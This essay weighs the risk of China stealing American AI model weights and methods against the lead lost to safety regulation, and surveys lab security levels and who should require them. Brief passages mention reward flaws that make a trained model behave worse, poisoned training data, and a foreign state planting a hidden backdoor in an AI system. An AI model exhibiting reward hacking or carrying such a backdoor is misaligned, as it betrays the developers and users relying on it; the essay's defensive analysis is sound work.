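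Some methods would be worth less to a thief with fewer chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his made-up example, a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each token, is 1.1 times as efficient as the standard design in a small run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. This would protect the labs more from a small company or a university than from a developer such as Moonshot AI, which can afford fairly large runs.

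Like the trend Aschenbrenner relied on, Kaplan's statement does not show how much of the progress came from secrets. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish thinks the company trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, though he acknowledges that it cannot see their data. If he is right, Anthropic has methods that even other American labs lack, and a Chinese developer would gain most from stealing those.

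### What East German spies brought home

The best measurement of what a country gains from industrial espionage comes from the Cold War. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson 2020) links the information that East German informants in the West sent home between 1970 and 1989 to the productivity gap between West and East Germany in each sector of industry. The data covered the entire flow of this information, according to an earlier version of the paper (Meyersson and Glitz 2017). Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output a sector gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Comparing sectors makes it easier to separate the effect of spying from changes that affected the whole East German economy.

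They found that the stolen information significantly narrowed the gap. Without it, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. According to ITIF (2020), an American think tank's summary of the paper's earlier version, West Germany was then 3.6 times as productive. On these figures, East German productivity was about 28 per cent of the West German level after two decades of spying, and would have been about 24 per cent without it.

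The gain was modest but cost very little. According to ITIF, the earlier version estimated that a programme costing €11 million returned more than 500 times as much. It also estimated that espionage raised productivity in the electronics industry by 41 per cent. Its estimate for the whole economy, 10.3 per cent, was lower than the published one, so the other figures may be somewhat out of date too. Still, with returns anywhere near these, Beijing would have good reason to spy on AI labs even if it expected to save only a few weeks.

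Two of the published findings suggest that China could gain more from AI labs than East Germany did from West German industry. East Germany's gains came mainly from relatively few high-quality pieces of information, and an AI lab's best secrets can be very short. They were also particularly large in sectors where it was already close to the West German frontier. Chinese AI developers are only months behind, so they should be able to understand and use most of what they steal.

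However, the study measures factory productivity over twenty years, which nobody can convert into months of lead in AI. It does suggest that theft can help a country with a weaker industry, since stolen information measurably helped East Germany. But theft does not necessarily close the gap, since East Germany had informants all over the West for two decades and remained far behind.

### Why stolen weapon designs did not let China catch up

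Jeffrey Ladish used China's theft of F-35 designs to show what a determined state can steal. Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, doubt that such thefts help much. They argue that military technology has become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. Scholars of international relations generally assume the opposite, that rising states enjoy an "advantage of backwardness" because they can use the leader's research without paying for it. Imperial Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, but China has struggled to bring its fighters up to the American standard.

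The main obstacle to copying a weapon is the industry needed to make it. Two researchers' core argument, as summarized by The Diplomat (2019), is that this industrial base has become more complex, which makes copying harder. A manufacturer with drawings of a jet engine, for example, still has to learn how to cast the blades. In an interview with Gady (2019), they concluded that China would not be able to gain military superiority by stealing.

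Most of this argument doesn't apply to model weights because, as Ladish noted, running them takes no factory. Stealing them is like duplicating finished fighters and paying only for the fuel. They also need little integration, since a model that can write software or find flaws in it needs only a computer and some tools.

The argument applies better to the model after that. To improve on the stolen weights, a developer needs training data, software that keeps thousands of chips working together, and tasks for the model to practise on. Anthropic runs thousands of such practice environments, according to 机器之心, and a mistake in how one of them rewards the model can make the model behave worse. None of this comes with the weights, so a thief may have an excellent model but no way to develop its successor.

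Methods fall somewhere in between. An idea that fits into one sentence, such as a better way to reward a model during training, could work in another lab within weeks. A complete training pipeline is more like the jet engine, because it depends on the lab's own chips, software and experienced staff.

China is also much better placed in AI than it was in fighter aircraft. Its developers have trained models that trail the best American ones by a few months, so they already have most of the "factory" that Gilli and Gilli consider the obstacle. The exception is advanced chips, which are as hard to manufacture as anything in a fighter.

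### If AI does the research

So far, the American lead has roughly limited how many months China could save by stealing weights. A stolen model that can do AI research could save more than that, because it would also speed up China's own progress.

Suppose American labs are three months ahead of China when they build a model that triples the speed of their research, while China continues at the old pace. After a year, the American lead has grown to 27 months of progress, measured at the old pace. If China instead steals the model on the first day but, with fewer chips, can only double its speed, it is 12 months of progress behind after a year. The theft saves China 15 months of progress, although the American lead was only three months at the time of the theft.

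This result depends heavily on chips, because AI systems that do research need compute for their experiments as well as for their own thinking. If a shortage of chips limits the stolen model to speeding up Chinese research by only 20 per cent, China is nearly 22 months behind after a year, and the theft has saved about five months. The stolen model would also become outdated faster than today's models do, because the American labs would replace theirs with better ones every few weeks.

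Thiergart and colleagues treat a lab close to fully automated AI research as a primary case for the highest security level. They expect such a lab to get more value from using a model for research than from selling access to it. The lab might then keep its best model to itself for longer, which would leave theft as the only way for a rival to get it.

It is unclear how close the labs are to this point. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. McCandlish expects AI that works on algorithms to speed up progress even if training runs do not get much larger. But Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, none reliably met its standards. The models did best at well-defined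 work such as coding and data analysis, but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results, which are a large part of an AI researcher's job.

A model with those weaknesses can still save researchers a lot of time, so a stolen one would probably already speed up Chinese research somewhat. The 15 months in the example would require a model that can also choose the experiments.

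## Theft and regulation compared in days of lead

Stealing a newly released American model would shorten the American lead by about three months, and stealing an unreleased one might shorten it by six. Complying with safety rules mostly takes money and staff time, so a fair comparison has to convert these into days of lead too. Scott Alexander's essay in Astral Codex Ten is a useful starting point because it gives a cost for safety laws and a rate for converting compute into time.

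### How Alexander reached 1 to 2 per cent

Alexander looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball. Broadly, these would make the largest developers publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government about any that could.

He treated testing as the main direct expense. Two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, already run such tests, on annual budgets he puts at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a lab, because labs pay higher salaries. He expected OpenAI to spend $25 to 75 billion on training GPT-6, so testing would add at most 0.1 per cent. People who work at AI labs told him that complexity, personnel and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1 per cent. He added perhaps another 1 per cent for the rules he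 expected campaigners to ask for next, such as outside audits.

The training cost is the weakest number here. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, puts the cost of this year's frontier training programmes in the hundreds of millions of dollars and projects $1 to 3 billion per model for late 2027. Testing at $25 million would add 5 per cent to a $500 million programme, fifty times the share Alexander's arithmetic gives. But $25 million is a year's budget and would cover several models, and a lab also pays for experiments. If the lab spent $5 billion a year on research (an invented figure), the tests would add 0.5 per cent. Alexander's 1 to 2 per cent may therefore be about right, although his arithmetic is not good evidence for it.

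### Other estimates

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, it covers large developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. There seems to be no independent published estimate of what the law costs a frontier lab.

SB 53 is lighter than SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that SB 1047 would have required safety measures before training began and annual outside audits, with penalties of up to 30 per cent of a model's compute cost for repeat violations. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation and gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident, rather than 72 hours.

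The European Union's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The closest thing to a cost estimate for frontier models is the *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) from The Future Society, a non-profit that favours strict rules. It models a stricter draft from the European Parliament. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, it estimates about €644,000 for internal evaluations, €410,000 for external ones, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total of €1.4 million is 0.07 per cent of an investment of nearly €2 billion.

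But that investment includes chips, which a developer can reuse for later models. If one model accounted for a tenth of the investment, compliance would add 0.7 per cent.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a much higher estimate, from 2021, that the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17 per cent of the cost of an AI system. But much of the compliance cost is fixed, so the percentage depends on the size of the project. *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* gives a German government estimate of roughly $600,000 to get a high-risk system started. That is 17 per cent of a $3.5 million project and 0.12 per cent of a $500 million one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise predicts that compliance will be a small fraction of development costs for the few companies that can afford frontier training.

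Government estimates of the compliance burden may be too low. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. The department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Industry groups called this a significant underestimate, and the head of a payments company guessed that the rule could cost a firm up to $815,500 a year. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to estimate the hours as if they were compliance officers. The highest answer was 1,140 hours in the first year, though a chatbot's guess is weak evidence. But even $815,500 is less than 0.2 per cent of the cost of a $500 million training programme.

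So 2 per cent looks reasonable for the direct cost of rules like these, and 10 per cent looks high. Neither figure includes most of the delay, which could matter much more.

### From percentages to days

Alexander equates a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years of progress, though he doesn't derive the figure. If every tenfold increase is worth the same amount of time, a lab whose costs rise by a fraction *c* loses:

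days lost = log10(1 + *c*) × 365 to 730

At 2 per cent, log10(1.02) is about 0.0086, so the lab loses 3 to 6 days. Alexander also considers a true cost of 10 per cent, which would lose the lab 15 to 30 days.

Spending trends give a rough check on Alexander's conversion. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites Epoch AI's finding that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, costs rise tenfold in about 22 months and 2 per cent in just under six days. The latter figure is near the top of Alexander's range.

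These losses are small compared with what other policies might gain. Anthropic thinks that stopping distillation and chip-control evasion could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months.

### The break-even chance of theft

The expected losses from theft and from a rule are equal when the chance of theft equals the days of lead lost to the rule divided by the days a theft would lose. If the real chance is higher, America can expect to lose more days of lead to theft than to the rule. The figures in the table are illustrations, not forecasts.

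| Effect of the rule | Lead lost | Break-even chance if a theft gives China 90 days | Break-even chance if it gives China 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training costs rise 2% | 3 to 6 days | 3.5 to 7% | 1.7 to 3.5% |
| Training costs rise 10% | 15 to 30 days | 17 to 34% | 8 to 17% |
| Progress stops for 30 days | 30 days | 33% | 17% |
| Progress stops for 90 days | 90 days | 100% | 50% |
| Progress stops for 180 days | 180 days | None high enough | 100% |

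A rule that delays American progress by 90 days shortens the American lead by at least as much as one theft that gains China 90 days, even if the theft is certain. A longer delay shortens the lead by more than one such theft.

Nobody knows the real chance of theft. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, reports that a poll at AI security workshops found a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. Read generously as an 80 per cent chance over nearly five years, that is about 29 per cent a year. People who attend security workshops probably worry about theft more than most, but even a quarter of that rate would reach the break-even point for a 2 per cent rule. The full rate would not comfortably exceed the break-even point for a 10 per cent rule.

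### A stolen model goes out of date

The table favors the claim that weak security helps China more than safety regulation does, because it counts a theft at its peak value. A stolen model loses value as China's own models improve, while a rule keeps reducing the American lead for as long as it is in force.

If a theft is worth 90 days at first and the gain shrinks steadily to nothing over the next 90, it shortens the American lead by only 11 days when averaged over a year. The break-even chance of theft for a 2 per cent rule rises to between 28 and 57 per cent a year. To match a 10 per cent rule, China would have to steal an average of 1.4 to 2.7 models a year. Stealing an unreleased model worth 180 days would shorten the average lead by 44 days, bringing the break-even chance for a 2 per cent rule back down to between 7 and 14 per cent.

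The right measure depends on why the lead matters. If the concern is a crisis, or a race to build the first AI that can improve itself, the smallest gap is what matters. For ordinary commercial competition, the average gap is a more sensible measure, and by that measure one stolen model does less damage.

A thief with lasting access could also steal each new model as it appeared and keep the full 90-day gain all year. The break-even chances would then be as low as those in the table.

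Methods leak separately from weights, and they stay useful for longer. Dean assumes that about 0.5 per cent of the employees with wide access to a leading American lab's secrets were passing them to China, rising to 1 per cent in 2026. That is 5 of 1,000 employees at first and 20 of 2,000 later. He bases this loosely on the share of spies in the Manhattan Project, so it is a guess. But if leaks are that common, the chance of theft hardly matters, and the comparison depends on how much the leaked methods help China. They would outweigh a 2 per cent rule if they kept China just 3 to 6 days further forward than it would otherwise be.

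### What better security could prevent

Better security makes theft from a lab less likely but does not rule it out, so weak security accounts only for the added risk. Under Dean's definition, a lab at a given security level has a 95 per cent chance of stopping a single attempt by the class of attacker matched to that level.

Suppose China makes five independent attempts in a year to steal a lab's model. If the lab stops each one with 80 per cent probability, it has a 67 per cent chance of losing the model at least once. If it stops each one with 95 per cent probability, the chance is 23 per cent. This reduction of 44 percentage points saves about 40 days of lead if we count a theft at its peak effect of 90 days, and about 5 days if we average the effect over the year. The first figure is far more than the lead lost to a 2 per cent rule, and the second is about the same.

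### Waiting costs more than testing

By Alexander's conversion, a 2 per cent rise in costs sets a lab back 3 to 6 days. A rule that made it stop work for two weeks would set it back at least twice as long, even if the tests were free.

The Future Society's estimate assumes that the additional internal evaluation of a 10^26 model takes a small team more than five months. If that team works alongside the people training the model, the 0.07 per cent in compliance costs amounts to three to five hours of lead. If everyone has to wait for the team to finish, the delay is about 160 days, which is longer than the American lead in released models. So a legislator who wants to protect the lead should worry more about whether the lab can keep working during a test than about what the test costs.

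Even a long wait may hold up only the release, as in the June suspension reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A month of this takes 30 days off the lead in models people can buy, but it may barely reduce the lead in labs' internal models, which matter more if the fear is that China will be first to automate AI research.

### If research slows down

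Rohit Krishnan objects in Strange Loop Canon that compliance slows the whole organisation. If he is right, adding up costs doesn't capture the full delay, because each year a slower lab falls further behind where it would have been. Paying 2 per cent more for compute sets a lab back 3 to 6 days once, while running its research 2 per cent slower sets it back about a week every year. At 10 per cent slower, it loses 90 days in two and a half years.

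This is probably the best argument against Alexander's estimate. But it would be surprising if laws that mainly require disclosure and testing caused a 10 per cent slowdown. Krishnan himself notes that the major labs already spend enormous sums on evaluating and monitoring their models, and regulation slows them only if it requires work they would not otherwise have done.

The conversion also assumes that compute determines how fast AI advances. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives some support for this, arguing that the length of the tasks AI can complete grows in proportion to compute, partly because investment in compute also produces better algorithms. Its model excludes the case that worries people most, in which AI improves its own software without more compute. And if algorithms matter as much as Kaplan thinks, researchers' time is worth more than the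 conversion implies. Testing by outside evaluators would then reduce the lead less than testing that takes a lab's best people off their experiments.

Progress has also sped up since Alexander wrote. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) finds that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago, as Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR had unusual access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the result properly.

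If the finding is right, a lab can make up for a small rise in costs in about half the time, but a month of waiting now means losing twice as much progress. A theft worth 90 days also gives away twice as much.

### Which rules the comparative claim covers

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, goes through five principles Dario Amodei proposed for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs with employee-level access, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and pacing the frontier.

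Weak security very probably helps China more than disclosure rules such as SB 53 do. It probably also helps China more than risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators do, as long as these run alongside development. The comparison is close for a mandatory one-month wait. If the wait stops research, weak security helps China more only if there is at least a one-in-three chance of a theft that costs the US 90 days of lead, or if thefts are repeated.

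This calculation doesn't work for laws about how businesses use AI. Rinehart calculates from California's own figures that the state's rules on automated decisions could cost $18 billion to $28 billion over ten years. But the businesses that use AI would pay most of that, so the figure is little help in estimating how the rules would affect the lead in frontier models.

A speed limit or a pause is different because it is meant to slow development. If only the United States stops, it loses a day of lead for every day it waits, however little the rule costs to administer. If the United States led by three months and paused for six, China would end up three months ahead, assuming Chinese labs kept their pace. Theft alone can't put China ahead, because copying the best American model only brings China level with it.

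Chinese labs might not keep up their pace, especially if they depend on American models to learn from. Krishnan also doubts Alexander's prediction that China will stay content to follow closely and win on applications. He points out that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, believes in superintelligence, and that the Communist Party can redirect capital quickly when it sees a strategic opportunity.

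Few people who want a pause want America to pause alone. Pause AI, the most extreme group Alexander discusses, asks mainly for a treaty that China would also sign. Alexander thinks even a treaty could help China, which could keep improving its chips while both sides stopped building AI and be in a stronger position when the treaty ended. Amodei asks for slower progress, not a halt. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it.

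OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that labs adopt common limits on capability and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If only American labs observed such a limit, a Chinese lab three months behind would catch up three months after they reached it, unless they had met the condition for crossing it by then.

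## What stronger security would cost, and who would require it

Better security can also shorten the American lead, because it takes money that could have paid for research and slows researchers down. Anyone who would rather secure the labs than regulate them should count these losses the same way they count the losses from a safety rule.

Reviewers put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. According to *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda that draws on more than 20 experts, a lab could reach level 3 in about a year and level 4 in two to three years with private investment. Level 5 would take at least five years and active support from national security agencies. Three of the agenda's twelve writers work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI labs, and they disclose that their recommendations could bring it business.

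### What a lab would have to change

Much of the work for level 4 is isolating systems further, checking suppliers more thoroughly and giving fewer people access to the weights, all of which a lab should already be doing to some extent at level 3. Dean assumed that around 1,000 employees of a leading lab worked with the weights in late 2024. A lab can reduce that number without building anything, though researchers who lose access will have to work through slower, more restricted software. Hardware limits on outgoing data, which RAND asks for at level 4, take longer to put in place because the lab needs them at every site that holds the weights.

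Level 5 requires rebuilding much of the lab. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues covers only measures a lab must plan years ahead, such as changes to buildings and chips, so the full list will be longer. They want labs to have the option of level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

Under the draft, the lab's research network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The computers that handle the weights sit in "weight enclaves" within this network, each in a single building. A physical limit on outgoing data stops the weights from leaving even if every other protection fails. Only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed can run in an enclave, and researchers cannot program there interactively. They have more freedom on the rest of the network, where AI models can also run experiments in confined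 environments.

The limit on outgoing data makes it hard to train one model across several data centres, which usually have to exchange updates about as large as the model. For a model the size of Kimi K3, an update is 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Sending it at one megabit per second, a rate slow enough to expose a thief, would take more than eight months. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across several sites may be infeasible, and speculate that labs could carry encrypted drives between buildings once a day. A lab could avoid the problem by using one enormous data centre, if it can find enough power in one place.

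The buildings follow the rules for rooms where American agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. They have shielding against radio emissions, interlocking doors, no wireless devices and, unless safety codes require them, no windows. The draft sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each higher level. Only people at the top level may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Since every access point to the network must be inside such a room, most researchers would need either top-level clearance or an escort.

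The chips may be the hardest part to speed up. A level 5 chip has to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the server around it or physically tampers with the chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend partly on the server's main processor for this protection, and commercial manufacturers do not design chips to resist physical attacks. New protections take years to develop, so labs have to press chip companies for them now. *AI Security Priorities* suggests instead a sealed module that stores the weights and does all the computing inside, with only a narrow channel for questions and answers. This would leave an attacker much less software to exploit, but researchers still have to find a way to prevent someone from reconstructing the weights from the answers.

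Some of the problems have no known solution. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to screen all incoming data for hidden attacks on their models, but say the best available methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. They are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough, or whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state. So a lab could spend whatever the draft requires and still be vulnerable to a top-priority Chinese operation.

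Selling access to a level 5 model would also be difficult, because a network with no outside connections cannot serve customers over the internet. This matters less for the kind of lab the draft describes, whose best model is worth more for doing research than for selling. A lab that still depends on sales would have to give up the revenue or keep another copy somewhere less secure, where thieves would target it.

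### Time and money

Estimates of how long it would take to reach level 5 depend heavily on who does the work. Dean expects it to take about 12 months from level 3 if the government makes it a top priority and highly capable AI helps with the security work. *AI Security Priorities* gives five years as the minimum for a partnership between labs and government. The task force's date of 2028 or 2029 is a target. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, labs on the default path seem likely to automate AI research before they reach level 5.

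The best-known cost estimate is Sella Nevo's, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, thinks full-scale data centres at level 5 would cost tens of billions of dollars. Only part of that would be for security, since any data centre of that size is expensive. For example, if a secure site cost $30 billion and an ordinary one with the same chips cost $24 billion (both invented figures), security would account for $6 billion.

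More alarmingly, Jeffrey Ladish guesses that level 5 might take a third of an AI company's budget. A company that spent that much on security would in effect pay 50 per cent more for the same research. By Scott Alexander's conversion of compute into time, that would set the company back by 64 to 129 days, roughly the whole American lead in released models. A safety law that raised costs by 2 per cent would set it back by 3 to 6 days.

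### How much research would slow

Stronger security would take time as well as money. Mehta reports that Brianna Rosen expects it to slow the development of models, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. Leopold Aschenbrenner's figure of 10 per cent was an illustration. The table shows how different slowdowns would affect the American lead if China kept its current pace.

| Research slows by | Lead lost after one year | Lead lost after two years |
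|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 days | 7 days |
| 3% | 11 days | 22 days |
| 10% | 37 days | 73 days |
| 25% | 91 days | 183 days |

Security that slows research by even 3 per cent shortens the American labs' lead over China by more in its first year than a safety law that adds 2 per cent to costs. Stronger security could easily shorten the lead by more than the regulation that some supporters of stronger security oppose.

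Unlike most safety rules, however, hardening also protects the lead. In the earlier example, a lab that raised its chance of stopping each of five attempted thefts from 80 to 95 per cent saved about 40 days of lead a year, counting each theft at its peak effect. By that measure, hardening saves more lead than it loses in the first year if it slows research by less than about 11 per cent. If we average the gain and the loss over the year, the limit is under 3 per cent. Both limits fall in later years, because the lost research time accumulates while each stolen model goes out of date.

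These limits probably understate the benefit, because they leave out stolen methods, which stay useful for longer than weights. But protecting methods also slows researchers down the most. In Dean's scenario, a lab cuts the number of people with access to its latest secrets from about 2,000 to 200. If 1 per cent of them are passing secrets to China, the number of leakers falls from 20 to 2. Nearly all of the 1,800 people who lose access are honest, and some will repeat experiments that a colleague already knows to be a waste of time. Dean's lab can tolerate this because AI is doing most of its research by then, but a lab that still depends on its people would be slowed down much more.

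Nevo proposes building the tools and facilities for level 5 now but not necessarily using them yet. Preparation costs money but lets researchers keep working as they do today. The lab accepts the slowdown only when it has a model worth that much protection. This seems the most sensible approach for the measures that take years to build. But it would not protect methods that leak before the lab starts using them, and a lab under pressure from competitors may keep delaying.

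### Why a company would spend too little

A company pays for all of its security but bears only part of the loss when someone steals its work. In an invented example, stronger security costs $500 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by 40 percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $500 million, the security saves the company an average of $200 million a year, which is less than its price, so the company has no commercial reason to buy it. If the same theft would cost the country $5 billion, the security saves the country an average of $2 billion a year, four times its price. The company's loss could well be smaller than the country's in practice, because the company can go on selling a model after China has copied it.

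Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden flaw in an AI system to exploit in a future war. The company loses almost nothing, because its profits are unaffected until the flaw is used.

Competition makes the problem worse, as Ladish warned. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) says that without a common regulatory minimum, a few motivated companies adopt stronger safety controls while others neglect basic safeguards. A rule that applied to every American lab would solve the problem among them, but it would not bind Chinese developers, so the American industry as a whole could still lose some of its lead.

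Security staff from both OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the level 5 draft, and both companies have hired former intelligence officers. But the standard is voluntary, and meeting it would cost much more than helping to write it.

### Security duties are regulation

If the labs won't voluntarily pay for enough security, the government can pay for it or require it. A law that made a lab reach level 4 before training its next model would be an AI safety regulation by any ordinary definition. Officials would have to write the standard, inspect the lab and punish it for falling short. Rohit Krishnan's worries about vague rules, compliance work and expanding agencies would apply to this law at least as much as to SB 53, which requires far less.

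People who want the government to require better security instead of regulating AI are choosing one kind of regulation over another. They may have good reasons, since security rules protect America's lead, unlike most testing rules, but they cannot consistently object to AI regulation in principle.

So far, American law mostly requires labs to describe their security. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The law sets no minimum, so a lab can comply by saying it defends its weights only against criminals and then doing so. Labs also have a reason to promise little, because promising more exposes them to more legal risk.

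New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the hardware it runs on. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories must name the attackers they intend to stop, including both non-state outsiders and insiders, a standard close to RAND's level 3. The code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, because guarding it would achieve little.

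| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Duty concerning weights |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish security practices and follow them |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Publish security practices and follow them |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Enforceable since August 2026 | Reach an "adequate" level, which the code puts near level 3 |
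| US defence law for 2026 | Framework without a deadline | Meet security requirements, for direct military contractors only |

No federal law appears to require frontier labs to secure their weights to a particular level. Keith (2026), in *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards*, reported on 2 December that technology and policy experts wanted AI developers and critical infrastructure operators to cooperate more. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* announces a letter in which a Democratic and a Republican senator ask the administration for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats. The letter shows bipartisan support but is not binding.

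Requiring labs to reach a security level does more than requiring disclosure, but only if someone can check that they have reached it. *AI Security Priorities* warns that regulators still lack practical ways to verify whether a lab meets the existing standards, and that companies may learn to satisfy auditors without becoming harder to steal from. The December dispute illustrates the difficulty, because Anthropic objects that RAND rated it without seeing its internal systems. One model for a better check is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor site. Nevo would also have American agencies attack the labs every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords, and a lab would find it hard to dispute the result of a successful attack.

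### Objections to hardening

American labs depend on foreign researchers, and intensive vetting may drive them away. The government normally grants security clearances only to citizens, so copying its system would exclude many of the people who build the models. Toner opposes general measures against immigrants and wants "a scalpel" that would let labs identify individuals who should not see the most sensitive secrets. *AI Security Priorities* mentions that investigators could do this by using parts of the clearance process, such as checks for ties to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance.

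This answer works well at level 4, where most staff never need access to the weights. It works less well at level 5, because the draft standard would put most researchers through the deepest vetting. Government-style investigations cover a person's finances, foreign contacts, mental health treatment and social media. An honest researcher with offers from several countries might well decide to work elsewhere.

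State employment laws may also discourage labs from vetting and monitoring staff so closely. Nevo points out that rules for nuclear power offer a precedent for exceptions, and Toner asks for clearer law. Exceptions would give employers a great deal of power over their staff, so Congress should probably limit them to jobs with access to the weights or the most valuable methods.

Antitrust law is easier to deal with. American labs already share some information about attacks under a 2015 law, but Toner has heard in private conversations that their lawyers advise them to limit what they share. She wants the Justice Department to say plainly that companies may cooperate on defence. That statement would be much narrower than the waiver Dario Amodei sought for safety cooperation. Even David Sacks, who called Amodei's proposal a cartel, could support such a statement.

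Secrecy might also hide dangers from the public. Toner replies that the public mostly needs to know what a model can do, what goals the developer trains it to pursue and why the developer thinks it is safe. This information wouldn't help a rival much in building a model. Where the details are sensitive, an auditor can examine them at the lab's offices under a non-disclosure agreement. The company's secrets are already exposed to spies, so sharing them with a government office that has better security may add little risk.

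Her reply is convincing about test results but less so about staff who want to report a problem. The draft standard would place a lab's most trusted employees under special confidentiality duties and restrictions that continue after they leave. These employees are the most likely to know if an unreleased model is dangerous. Toner supports a federal law to protect AI whistleblowers, and anyone who wants level 5 has a strong reason to support it.

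The last objection is that more secure weights may make both countries race harder, because winning would be worth more. This could happen, but labs with poor security are already racing about as fast as their money and chips allow, which leaves limited room to speed up. Security might also help the two countries slow down together, because an agreement is worth little if one side can secretly take the other's models. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that sealed hardware could let each side verify how the other uses its models.

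### Who would do it

The least demanding option is for the government to help labs that want it. The National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works with AI companies, already run small voluntary programmes. Toner wants to expand them and speed up security clearances, so that labs' staff can see intelligence about the people trying to steal from them. Rosen wants the government to give labs expertise as well as classified warnings. Such help costs little and should not slow research much, so supporters of the restraint argument can accept it. But each lab would still decide how much to spend on security, which leaves the incentive problem mostly unsolved.

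Others would make better security compulsory. Mehta reports that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Jason Ross Arnold and Mahmood want binding federal requirements, although Arnold would limit them to the most dangerous models. *AI Security Priorities* mentions several ways to ease the burden, including tax incentives, government contracts for labs that reach a verified level, and legal protection for those that follow best practice. A rule requiring level 4 in two or three years would fit the agenda's estimate of what private funding can achieve. A rule requiring level 5 by then would demand security that nobody yet knows how to build.

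Nevo favours facilities that the government owns and private partners help to run, like the Department of Energy's national laboratories. This would shift much of the cost from the companies to the public, which also bears most of the loss from a theft. Aschenbrenner goes further and expects that only a government project could protect the most advanced systems. The labs would have to trust an administration that in June ordered Anthropic to cut off its foreign employees from two of its models. Public-private partnerships can also run for more than twenty years, according to *AI Security Priorities*, and a site planned around today's chips and training methods may not suit the ones in use by the time it opens.

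The government could also try to deter Chinese theft by threatening to punish it. *AI Security Priorities* includes a national deterrence strategy, with prepared responses such as sanctions, among its ten most important measures. Such a strategy would not slow researchers. But the United States would have to detect the theft and be willing to act on evidence it may not want to publish. Beijing might also decide that a model that can do AI research is worth the sanctions.

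Nevo would start with small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train them. If a model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after training, it could be moved to such a site. The pilots would also show how much level 5 security slows people down before anyone spends tens of billions of dollars on the full version.
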